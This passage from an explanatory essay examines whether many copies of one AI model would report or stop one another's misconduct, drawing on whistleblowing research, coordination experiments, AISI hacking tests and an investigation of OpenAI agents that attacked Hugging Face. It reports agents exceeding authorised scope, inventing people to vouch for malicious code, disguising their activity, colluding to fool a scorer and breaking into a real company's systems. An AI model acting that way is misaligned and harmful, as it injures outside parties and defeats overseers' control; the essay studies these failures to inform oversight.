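The health-care figures fit this well, because a change in what the law offered employees coincided with a large change in what they did. The figures for auditors fit too. Auditors revealed 6 per cent of the frauds in Dyck and colleagues' sample before the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and 24 per cent afterwards, when a new professional standard had given them more responsibility for finding fraud. A change in auditors' characters does not explain the rise over those few years, although a change in the public mood may have contributed. By contrast, the researchers detected no effect from a new federal law that promised to protect employees who reported fraud.

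*Suspicious conspiracy theories* explains that the philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members have little to lose and much to gain by leaving it. If a supposed conspiracy is highly defectible but has lasted for years without a defector, that is a reason to doubt that it exists. A government can make frauds more defectible by paying informers, even if this doesn't make anyone more honest.

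Enforcing the law depends on people who break ranks. The Securities and Exchange Commission and shareholders' lawyers, whose job is to enforce the law, together revealed only about a tenth of the frauds that were exposed by someone other than the firm's own management. They mostly had to wait for somebody else to find the evidence. Courts need witnesses, and a reward works only if somebody who has seen the documents wants it. Rewards do make more people willing to come forward, since hardly anyone will ruin a career on principle, but many would at least consider it for $46.7 million.

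Another explanation is that power is divided among parties who want different things. A short seller who exposes a false balance sheet or a journalist who publishes a scoop is doing their job. Neither is a dissenter, because neither belongs to a group that expects them to keep quiet. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to the frauds with the largest fines and settlements, the share exposed by journalists rose from 13 to 24 per cent, probably because a bigger scandal does more for a reporter's career.

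This explanation fits the corporate evidence best. Of the frauds revealed by someone outside the company's management, 83 per cent were revealed by people who did not work for the company, and no single group revealed more than 17 per cent. The variety among these people came largely from their positions. Two people with the same temperament and upbringing will read a bank's accounts very differently if one works in its sales department and the other has bet heavily that its shares will fall.

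Outsiders and insiders need each other, however. Short sellers have to work from published reports, while a clerk can come across forged signatures during routine work. Dyck and colleagues found that access to inside information made people more likely to reveal a fraud, although this advantage disappeared in an analysis that gave more weight to the largest cases. Insiders in turn need somebody outside to tell, as Whitehurst did.

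Divided power also helps explain why governments have done much worse things than companies, as a critic of Katja Grace's comparison between AI systems and corporations pointed out. States can fine companies or shut them down, and competitors, newspapers and investors may gain from a company's disgrace. The governments behind the killings at Józefów and Tiananmen had subdued the courts and newspapers that might have opposed them, so the dissenters on their staff, unlike those in a company, had nowhere to take what they knew.

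Division within a government can also help, although it is often unclear whether generals who abandon a ruler have joined the people or are using them to get rid of a rival. Dawson College's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* (2017) questions whether the crowds forced one part of Egypt's regime to turn against another in 2011, as they seemed to when the president fell.

### What follows if every member is alike

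These explanations lead to different expectations about a bank that runs on a thousand copies of one AI. If wrongdoing was contained mainly by differences of character, the bank becomes more dangerous, because it loses the rare clerk who cannot be bribed or frightened, and a crooked banker no longer has to worry about which clerk that might be. This loss matters most for crimes that a single report can end, in countries where somebody will act on the report. It matters much less for crimes like the massacre at Józefów, where a minority refused to take part but did not stop the killing.

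If a moral minimum is what contained human wrongdoing, then containment among the copies depends entirely on whether they have it, as with any shared refusal. That may be difficult to know in advance. An examiner who interviewed the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 in Hamburg before the war would probably have passed nearly all of them, yet most of them later took part in mass shootings of Jews in occupied Poland.

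The legal explanation makes variety less important, provided that the copies care about what the law can offer or threaten. A reward large enough to persuade one copy should then persuade any other that has seen the same evidence. If they don't care, the law can't influence any of them. The banker can still go to prison, and investigators can read a copy's stored records but not a clerk's memory. But they have to know to look, and the banker has to have kept the records. A clerk who phones the regulator alerts investigators and gives them evidence that doesn't depend on those records.

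If people with opposed interests did most to contain wrongdoing, as the corporate figures suggest, then a bank staffed entirely by copies of one AI need not alarm anyone as long as its auditors, its regulator and the newspapers are independent of it. The danger comes when they all use the same model, because a fake account that looks harmless to the copy that opened it may also look harmless to the copy that audits it and the copy that sorts complaints at the regulator's office. But the auditing copy has different instructions and sees different documents, and among people a difference of position was often enough to contain wrongdoing. Whether it is enough among copies depends on how far a new role changes what a model does.

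## How alike copies of one model act

The chance that a thousand copies include a dissenter depends on how much of their behavior is shared and how much varies from run to run. Researchers can measure this by running one model many times on the same task.

### Misconduct in some runs and not in others

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked seven models to break into simulated computer networks. It let them use the real internet to download tools and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI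 found no evidence of real harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

Mythos 5 broke the rules in 21 per cent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 per cent. All copies of a model share whatever in its weights contributed to that gap. But the weights cannot explain why 9 runs of Mythos 5 broke the rules and 34 did not. A run picked at random from all 122 has an 8 per cent chance of being one that broke the rules. If another run of the same model is known to have broken them, the chance rises to about 17 per cent. Rule-breaking was therefore correlated among copies of a model, but far from uniform.

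The 43 runs of Mythos 5 differed in more than sampling. AISI used two different networks, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond its limits to solve the task. The runs also affected each other. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had set up. Some of the nine may have misbehaved only because an earlier one had, like the later rioters in Granovetter's square.

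OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. This omission, common to all the runs, is another possible cause. It could have made every copy more likely to misbehave, but it does not explain why only some did.

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, this time entirely in simulation and again without the filters. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed an attack on simulated software outside the scope of its task in 29.2 per cent of runs. The figure was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5.

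If every run had faced the same situation, a rate of 29.2 per cent would mean that about three copies in ten went out of bounds while the rest, with the same weights, did not. A manager who ran one copy would probably see nothing wrong. But if the copies' choices were independent, the chance of at least one offender among ten copies would be about 97 per cent (1 − 0.708^10). At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, it would be 48 per cent for ten copies and more than 99 per cent for a hundred.

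The same average could also arise if every copy attacked in 29 per cent of situations and no copy attacked in the rest. In a fleet working on one task, either every copy would then attack or none would.

Some details of the test suggest which habits the copies shared. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. If a model never does something in any run, the weights are probably the reason, while behavior that appears in only some runs may depend on sampling or on small differences earlier in the session.

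Instructions can change the rate of misbehaviour in every copy at once. The software company MindStudio reports that in simulated hacking challenges GPT-6 Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent), but in only 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent) after researchers made the rules more explicit. If these second-hand figures are right, clearer instructions cut the rate without any change to the model's weights. Even at 0.4 per cent, a thousand copies acting independently would have a 98 per cent chance of including at least one that went out of bounds.

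OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's coding tasks, OpenAI also found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra as in its predecessor.

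Training may have removed the kind of failure OpenAI knew about but left related ones in place. The models may also have behaved differently because they suspected they were being tested, a problem that both AISI and OpenAI acknowledge. In either case, a bank that had relied on the reassuring result would have been wrong about all its copies at once.

Copies were more uniform in what they could do. In a later AISI exercise, agents had to take control of a well-defended simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The exercise tested ability on one task, so it doesn't measure how often a copy would choose to attack a network without authorisation.

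### Errors that copies share

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated shared variation from fresh variation more carefully, although mostly for mistakes rather than misconduct. They generally put each question to the same model at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts. Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely the separate answers scatter around that average. With squared distances,

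error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose the bank has 100 false accounts and asks its copies to estimate the number. If every copy answers 110, the squared error is 100, and all of it comes from bias. If half answer 90 and half 110, the average is right, so the squared error is still 100 but all of it comes from variance. If half answer 100 and half 120, bias and variance contribute 100 each, and the error-incoherence is one half. Copies share the same bias, while the variance comes from differences between runs.

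The models included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family. They answered exam questions, repaired software and responded to questions about AI safety. On all these tasks, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Harder questions usually take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much less consistent but about as accurate.

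Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a step-by-step search for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their systematic errors (bias) shrank faster than their inconsistent ones (variance).

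Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced AI systems fail on complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, disloyal copies would be less of a concern, because copies that each went wrong in a different way would not be conspiring.

However, error-incoherence compares runs with each other, so a model can score high on it and still act very purposefully in a single run. AISI's worst-behaved run persisted with its scheme, and when somebody publicly challenged its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Most runs with the same weights did nothing similar. Hägele and colleagues also used tasks in which they believed the training objective matched what people wanted, and they acknowledged that bias could come to dominate where it does not. Their models dated from 2025, so the results may not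 hold for newer ones that work on a task for many hours.

Separating bias from variance also shows how much a second opinion from another copy can help. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers to each of a set of science questions from OpenAI's o4-mini and averaged them in groups. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, while the bias stayed the same. Among the bank's copies that answer 100 or 120, averaging a hundred answers cuts the variance from 100 to 1, but the total error falls only from 200 to 101. Five copies that check a payment can therefore correct each other's random errors, but not an error that their weights incline them all to make. Averaging also works only before any copy acts, because the other four copies' answers can't undo a transfer that one has already sent.

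According to an older argument, models would become more alike as they grew. The argument concerned networks of the same kind trained from different random starting points or on different samples of data. In experiments, the variation between such networks rose with size at first, then peaked and fell. Traditional statistics suggests instead that more flexible models vary more, because they pick up accidents of their particular data. Some networks also seem to favour simple solutions even before training, so different training runs may produce similar models. On this view, very large models from different companies could turn out much the same, including in whether they were aligned.

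Supporters of the argument admitted that they had no precise definition of "alike", and that small remaining differences might matter a great deal. The argument also concerned differences between separately trained models, whereas Hägele and colleagues measured differences between runs of the same trained model. Both can be right, since larger models could resemble each other more on average while each becomes less consistent between sessions. The bank's thousand copies are all of one trained model, so the older argument is of little help in judging how they differ from each other. It is more relevant to whether the bank could gain variety by buying models from several companies.

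### Matching choices without a message

Silent plotting and the prisoner's dilemma between duplicates both depend on copies matching their choices without communicating. Researchers have measured part of this ability with simple games.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 AI models twelve tasks, such as naming a city, a colour or a letter of the alphabet. Each task had three versions. In the first version of the city task, the model could name any city. In the second, it would receive a reward only if another AI model, answering separately, named the same city. In the third, it would receive a reward only if the two answers differed. Each model answered every version 50 times, and 301 people in the United States did the same tasks. Ballestero and colleagues then calculated how often two answers from the same model matched, and how often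 two people's answers did.

| | Copies of one model | People |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for matching or differing | 58% | 14% |
| Reward for matching | 72% | 31% |
| Reward for differing | 27% | 4% |

The first row shows that copies gave the same answer about four times as often as people did when they had no reason to match. Every copy of a model had the same weights and saw the same words, so the disagreements in the other 42 per cent of pairs came from random sampling. Copies could also agree more often by reasoning about how to match. When the models could name any positive number, 6 per cent of their answers were the number 1, but this rose to 79 per cent when matching brought a reward.

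The copies were much worse than people at avoiding each other's choices. A person who wants to name a city that nobody else will name can draw on a holiday or a grandmother's birthplace. Two copies may both decide to name an obscure city and then pick the same one. Copies of Gemma 3 27B matched 93 per cent of the time even when they were supposed to differ, although copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched only 11 per cent of the time. If the bank told two copies to inspect different branches without saying which, both might choose the same one. Copies plotting together would have the same difficulty if they needed to take different roles.

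Giving copies different characters made their answers only a little more varied. Ballestero and colleagues told the models that they were answering for people with particular ages, occupations and backgrounds, taken from their human participants, but the copies' answers still varied much less than people's. Setting the sampling to its least random level made copies match more often in every version of the game. At the most random level they seemed to match less often, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

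In the prisoner's dilemma, copy 12 stays silent because it knows that copy 612 is a duplicate. Ballestero and colleagues tested whether this knowledge matters by telling models they were playing an identical copy. The models often mentioned this in their reasoning, but their rate of agreement changed by only about two percentage points on average. Models that answer without lengthy reasoning became significantly better at differing, though.

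Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, used games with tables of payoffs, like the one for copies 12 and 612. They told thirteen models only that the other players were running the same model. They compared the scores with a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both copies to inform, so two copies that both stay silent beat it. In the two-player games, two models consistently did better than the equilibrium, while most of the openly available models made only partial gains. Performance fell substantially in team games with four or more agents. A conspiracy of a thousand copies could therefore be much harder to arrange without communicating than one of two.

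An example in *GT-HarmBench* (2026) shows how copies can settle on the same choice. Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing a hospital's chief information officer, had to match another hospital's choice without contacting it. It picked the option called Alpha because Alpha came first, and reasoned that the other officer "faces the same logic". Most of the models in the paper coordinated this way.

Two exact copies of a model that try to match by picking the first option will succeed only if they see the options in the same order. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, shuffled the options in questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In the main comparison, seven openly available models together matched each other about as well as people did on the Amsterdam questions, and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Models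 from the same family agreed more. Giving a model more time to reason did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in the shuffled list.

Agreeing on a city or a hospital's choice is much easier than agreeing on how to deceive an auditor. In a 2025 experiment, copies of an older model rarely managed to collude without communicating.

### When copies use the same number

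Copies can share even differences that look random. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked each copy in a group of four to decide, without communicating, whether to take part in an unspecified activity. The group's loss was (*f* − 1/3)², where *f* is the fraction that took part, so the group did best when about a third did. Some prompts also included an irrelevant identifier, a long string of letters and digits like a booking reference.

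GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash treated the identifier as a random number and tended to take part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. When each of the four copies had its own random identifier, the group's results were close to those of four independent choices. But when all four received the same identifier, they made the same choice in 91 per cent of GPT-6 Sol's groups and 88 per cent of Gemini's, compared with the 19 and 22 per cent that Ezaki and colleagues expected from independent copies. The average rate of taking part hardly changed, so anyone who tested copies one at a time would not have noticed the problem.

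The group's loss also gives a rough estimate of the correlation between copies. If the average rate is exactly a third, the expected loss for a group of four is

(1/18) × (1 + 3*r*)

where *r* is the same correlation parameter as in the beta-binomial model. The loss is 0.056 for independent copies and 0.222 for copies that always choose alike. With a shared identifier, it was 0.21 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.19 for Gemini, so *r* was about 0.9 and 0.8. These are very high values, since even 0.5 was enough to make a report unlikely in the earlier example of the informers.

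Identical prompts alone did not produce this uniformity. Without an identifier, GPT-6 Sol's groups were unanimous 39 per cent of the time, not far above the 33 per cent that Ezaki and colleagues expected from independent choices. Sampling kept the copies' choices nearly independent until their context included a number they could use to choose. Another model, GPT-6 Luna, relied less on the identifier, and only 33 per cent of its groups were unanimous when their members shared one.

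Giving each copy a different identifier does not always solve the problem. Some common kinds of identifier begin with the time of their creation, so those in the experiment all had low values. With these identifiers, about 95 per cent of GPT-6 Sol's copies and 93 per cent of Gemini's took part, far more than the group needed. Telling the copies to choose at random and independently helped, but groups with a shared identifier were still unanimous 61 per cent of the time for GPT-6 Sol and 69 per cent for Gemini. Giving each copy a private random number worked much better, and all three models followed it in all 768 answers.

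Suppose each of the bank's copies has a 1 per cent chance of reporting a fraud, but they all use the same visible case number to decide. Usually none would report it, and occasionally nearly all would. Nobody has shown that copies decide whether to report crimes in this way, and Ezaki and colleagues studied small groups in a task with no moral content. Still, an honest manager could make the copies' choices more independent by giving each its own random number, while a crooked manager could give them all the same one.

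### Similar behaviour and shared goals

Copies can behave alike without aiming for the same outcome. If two copies both answer "Paris" when they are rewarded for matching, that shows only that they can coordinate when given a reason to. Ballestero and colleagues supplied the goal in the prompt, so their results measure how well copies can pursue a goal that people give them.

Ezaki and colleagues gave each group a shared goal, but the groups with a shared identifier still did worse than if nobody had taken part. This supports the warning, made in reply to Shulman's account of superorganisms, that agents with identical values can coordinate badly. Copies of a disloyal model could fail in the same way, even if they were all pursuing the same takeover.

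The results of Hägele and colleagues are indirect evidence about a model's goals. If a model's errors are mostly scattered, one consistent wrong goal is probably not causing them. But a model with a hidden goal of gaining power would have little reason to act on that goal when answering a chemistry exam question, so scattered mistakes there are weak evidence about what it would do if it controlled a bank.

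AISI's July test comes closest to showing what copies want from each other. AISI judged that the agents broke the rules to complete the task it had set them, so their misconduct shows how far they would go for an assigned goal. The offer to collaborate is more revealing, but two kinds of goal could explain it. An agent had a reason to help the others if it wanted the network broken into no matter who did it, or if it cared only about its own run and expected help in return. AISI had not made the agents compete, so an agent gave up very little by helping another, and the offer cannot show which kind of goal it had.

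## Whether copies report or stop one another

Copies of one model can behave differently from run to run, so if a bank uses a thousand of them, a few may take no part in a fraud. Those few protect customers only if they also stop the others or report the fraud. In July 2026, more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents found a way to talk to one another, and hundreds of them attacked another company. OpenAI didn't intend this, but it is the closest thing yet to a natural test of whether copies stop or report one another.

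### The attack on Hugging Face

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which tests AI agents, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Cotra also wrote the story about Magma, the company that runs vast numbers of copies of one model. The three spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents’ messages to one another and the logs of about 1,300 agents, including their private reasoning.

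On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a practice program to retrieve a piece of hidden data. ExploitGym's makers estimate that the data can't be retrieved that way in 30 to 40 per cent of the programs, which left many agents with an impossible task. Some of these agents looked for ways to cheat, and in doing so discovered that they could leave each other messages, although OpenAI had intended them to work in isolation.

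Over the next five days about 1,200 agents used the resulting message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out the right answer to any task. But they believed an automated scorer would read their logs and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI had apparently never installed. Many came to hope that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, held clues about the scorer. On 11 July one agent found a way into the company's systems, and about 700 agents eventually took part in the attack.

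Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face, which had good reason to object, shut out the rest the next day.

### The agents that objected

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined it, though some may have done so only briefly. At most 53 of them stayed out, so the 500 or so board users who never attacked Hugging Face were not a large group of objectors. Most of those 500 were probably not using the board when the attack peaked.

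Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused outright. It realised that another agent had probably uploaded harmful files to Hugging Face, called this malicious in its private reasoning, and decided to keep away. Another agent gained access that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It held back because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen access for other purposes.

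In one case an agent did stop another. An agent that had gained the use of an email account asked the board to consent to or veto a polite message asking a researcher for access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed it as social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away access, and the first agent obeyed. The objector signed itself 38148C and appears to be the same agent that found both the login details and the way in that started the attack. It apparently had no general objection to breaking into a company, but objected to approaching a real person under false pretences.

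A single objection was enough here because the agents had a custom of posting risky plans and letting others veto them. They also used it to avoid getting in each other's way. In *Ajeya Cotra*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview about the investigation, Cotra said the agents mostly obeyed these vetoes. But the custom was a weak safeguard. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a plan with higher stakes, got no reply and went ahead.

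The investigators found these cases while looking for other things. They ran twelve searches through all the logs for particular kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents, but did not search specifically for refusals. There may therefore have been more refusers than the one they found.

### Why nobody told a human

One of the twelve searches looked for agents that tried to alert people. It found between three and six that considered it, but none that tried.

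One of these agents noticed exposed login details and decided that reporting them was not its task. Another recognised a massive security breach, asked whether it could notify anyone, and observed that it had no user to notify. Others saw no way to report and did not look for one. Some agents posted their concerns on the message board instead. One called for urgent containment there after it saw a private key that another agent had presumably exposed. Frederic Whitehurst similarly wrote to his superiors at the FBI about bad forensic work, but this agent was appealing to the group that was carrying out the attack.

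A belief that the attack was allowed does not explain the agents' silence. In a sample of 10 to 30 logs, the investigators found many remarks showing that agents knew their behaviour was unintended. No agent in these logs concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the job. One agent noted that attacking an outside company went beyond the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

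That agent sounds like one of the people in Granovetter's square, who riot once enough others are rioting. The timing also fits, since about 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part until one of them confirmed that the way in worked, and the share then rose quickly to more than 90 per cent. But it would have risen the same way if hundreds of agents had each decided that the attack had become worthwhile, regardless of how many others were taking part.

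The reasons the agents gave fit this simpler explanation better. The investigators had an AI label the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. It found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 were acting on an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. If they are roughly right, most agents joined because they had the same problem and saw the same way to solve it. To stop them, a dissenter would have had to change their view of the attack, because simply refusing to join would hardly have discouraged them.

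### What silence from 1,200 agents implies

The informer formula gives about a 5 per cent chance that all 1,200 agents would stay silent if each independently had a 0.25 per cent chance of alerting a human. If none of 1,200 independent agents reported, an observer could therefore be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one agent in 400 would report. If each agent's chance were 1 per cent, as in the bank clerk example, all 1,200 would stay silent only about once in 170,000 times.

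These agents were not independent, because most had the same weights, all had similar instructions, and they read each other's messages. Under the beta-binomial model, with an average reporting rate of 1 per cent and a correlation of 0.1, a group of 1,200 would stay silent about 64 per cent of the time. Silence would then be the most likely result, although it would almost rule out a 1 per cent rate among independent agents. The incident is therefore closer to one observation than to 1,200 as evidence of what a different model, or the same model with different instructions, would do.

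In three to six of about 1,300 logs (0.2 to 0.5 per cent), an agent considered making a report. That is too few to show how often considering a report leads to making one. If each of six agents had a 40 per cent chance of reporting, there would still be a 5 per cent chance that none did. But the process usually failed before that stage, because many agents noticed that something was wrong and hardly any of them thought of telling a person. An employer who wants reports from such agents might achieve more by putting the idea in their instructions than by trying to make them braver.

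### How the agents came to be there

The board is a poor basis for estimating the model's honesty, because the 1,200 agents that found it were not a fair sample of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. If OpenAI launched 20,000, they were 6 per cent of the total, and they found the board largely because they were already looking for ways to cheat. An agent that was averse to cheating, or that had a task it could do, would have been much less likely to see the messages.

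The agents that never found the board might therefore have reported it at a higher rate if they had found it. This doesn't make the incident much more reassuring, because an agent can't report a plot it never finds. Human plotters have to work hard to hide what they are doing from honest colleagues. Here the plot spread mainly among agents that were already willing to break the rules, without anyone having to select them.

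Cotra told Dwarkesh Podcast that the overwhelming majority of agents active on the board had impossible tasks, but that some took part even though they could do theirs. One of these solved its task properly and then helped the others by confirming that their shortcut gave the same answer.

Training may explain a good deal of the cooperation. According to Cotra, the agents' training had made them very persistent, even with tasks that looked impossible. A researcher also told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they treated requests on the board almost as instructions. The investigators could not pursue this under their agreement with OpenAI. If the researcher is right, the agents may have cooperated because their developer had taught them to help any agent that asked, and agents with different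 weights but similar training might do the same. A developer could train that habit out, or limit it to agents that a human had introduced.

About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI calls HPIM ("highly-persistent internal model"), and about 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. The incident is therefore mostly evidence about copies of HPIM. Sol's involvement shows that agents did not need identical weights to join in, at least when both models came from the same company.

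The agents also had no obvious way to report misconduct, since nobody had given them a supervisor's address or told them what to do if they discovered it. This only partly excuses them, because many had obtained internet access without permission and at least one could send email. They put great effort into finding out how the scorer worked, but made no comparable effort to find somebody to warn. Still, an experiment with no reporting line cannot show how many agents would have used one.

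OpenAI had tried to keep the agents from communicating, which is one of the restrictions Drexler recommends to prevent collusion. The restriction failed, so the incident does not show how the agents would have behaved if they had been isolated, but it does show that a bank relying on isolation has to keep checking that its copies are isolated. Most of Drexler's other precautions were absent. The agents met repeatedly, had similar goals, and gained nothing by exposing one another.

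### What the agents gave up for each other

An amnesty or a reward can tempt a conspirator to inform on the others only if it cares about its own fate. AISI's July test did not show whether the agent that offered to work with others had a shared goal or a self-centred one. The Hugging Face incident provides more evidence about this, because agents repeatedly took risks that could gain them nothing.

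Some experiments on the board could help the other agents learn about the scorer but might ruin the volunteer's own run. In several of these, the volunteer's session would end before the result arrived, so it could not receive a favour in return. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents explained such choices as altruism or as help for the "collective". They saw a few explicit trades and did not notice any agents using the others' work without contributing their own. This suggests that the agents cared to some extent about a shared outcome.

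Most of the sacrifices were small, however. The organisers looked for volunteers that had little time left, and many volunteers thought they had already failed because they had seen an answer by improper means. One agent still had a large budget and was reluctant to give it up. After others urged it on, it reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another promised to take part, then asked for two more hours to work on its own task. A fellow agent pressed it to keep its word, saying that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds, and it seems to have given in. The agent that had invented one kind of experiment called off its own version minutes before the end because the benefit was too small to justify the risk to its task.

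Such sacrifices may reveal little about how much an agent values the success of others. Suppose an agent values its own success at 1 and that of each other agent at *w*, and that by ruining its own run it can raise the chance of success of 300 others by one percentage point each. That gain is worth 300 × 0.01 × *w*, or 3*w*, to the agent. If it thinks it has only a 5 per cent chance of success left, it will sacrifice its run whenever 3*w* exceeds 0.05, so it need only value another agent's success at a sixtieth of its own. If it thought it had a 90 per cent chance, it would have to value another agent's success at almost a third of its own.

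A manager might be able to use the same calculation to recruit an informer. An agent that thinks its own run will fail has very little to lose by leaving the plot, so some agents might have reported it honestly in return for a passing score, but nobody offered them one. How many would have accepted depends on how much they cared about the other agents, because hundreds of them might have lost their passing scores as a result of the report.

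### A participant as investigator

Reading millions of words of logs by hand would have taken too long, so the investigators gave much of the work to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided for free. That model had taken part in the attack, so the investigators were asking its copies to report on what other copies of it and copies of HPIM had done.

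Sol's copies in the investigation described the misconduct at length, identifying the attackers, the attempts to mislead the scorer and the agents that had thought of alerting people. None of Sol's copies on the board is known to have reported anything. Unlike those copies, the ones in the investigation had been asked to report, had a human to tell and had no task of their own that depended on the scorer. This is some of the best evidence that a change of role can turn copies of one model into useful informers.

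However, Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose log it was reading. One agent had used stolen access to submit a harmful change to a private Hugging Face project under an innocent-looking description. The copy of Sol that wrote this up did not make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first analyst might have made the behaviour sound worse than it was, on the grounds that the agent had obtained the board's approval. The investigators did not see either analyst plainly lie, but they could not be confident that they would have noticed a lie.

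This affects some of their findings more than others. If a warning had reached a human, that person would have known about it, so the finding that none did does not depend on Sol alone. The number of agents that refused or considered reporting depends much more on what Sol mentioned. Sol may have missed refusals, and may also have made half-hearted scruples sound more serious than they were.

The investigation had other limits. The investigators believed that the agents in their logs were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board, but parts of many logs were missing, so the logs recorded only a little over 90 per cent of that activity. The investigators could not question HPIM, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted even its own researchers' access to it. For the same reason, nobody could rerun the episode with a reporting line added. OpenAI also set the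 dates and topics of the investigation and could remove confidential material from the published account. The investigators stated that, apart from gaps they had pointed out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. One of those gaps concerned how OpenAI had trained HPIM, which might have helped to explain why its copies cooperated so readily.

### What 1,200 people would have done

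No one has tested 1,200 people in the same situation, but the evidence from human groups gives little reason to expect that one of them would have warned Hugging Face that week. The figures for corporate fraud suggested that an employee who knows about a fraud has about a one in 2,500 chance of exposing it. At that rate, there would be a 62 per cent chance that none of the 1,200 people reported anything. Even the highest rate that Grimes calculated from exposed secrets, 245 leaks per million people per year, would give 1,200 people only a 0.4 per cent chance of a leak within five days.

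Neither rate fits the case well. The employees had careers to protect, and many of the people in Grimes's examples may have thought they were keeping a legitimate secret. Strangers who watched each other break into a company might be more alarmed and less likely to keep quiet. Still, the comparison shows that five days of silence from 1,200 agents does not prove they were less likely than people to inform on each other.

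Human whistleblowers also tend to need help. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 to advise governments that want people to report breaches of AI regulations. It concluded that such a programme would work better if it paid rewards, protected those who came forward, let them remain anonymous, advised them beforehand, and had enough staff and money. Everyone in the sample was a whistleblower, so the cases cannot show what share of witnesses keep quiet. They do suggest that a fair comparison with the agents would involve humans without these supports, such as 1,200 contractors who each work alone on a job that may be impossible, with no supervisor or hotline, and discover that the others are cheating too. A contractor who reported the rest would get no reward and would expose her own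 cheating.

People would probably have differed more than the agents did in whether they joined the attack. A person can go to prison for breaking into a company's computers, and the agents had no such fear. Some contractors would have slept badly and told a husband or wife. Yet people can conform nearly as much as the agents did, even when the act is far worse. At Józefów, between 80 and 90 per cent of the policemen assigned to shoot did so.

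The secrets in Grimes's examples took between 6 and 25 years to come out, which gave people many chances to have second thoughts. An agent also has less time to reconsider, because its session may end within days and, unless someone has arranged otherwise, it won't reconsider anything after that. However, OpenAI could give the investigators a record of what more than a thousand conspirators had been thinking, which no prosecutor has ever had for a human conspiracy. When copies' logs survive, investigators may have to rely on them instead of on a participant who feels guilty years later.

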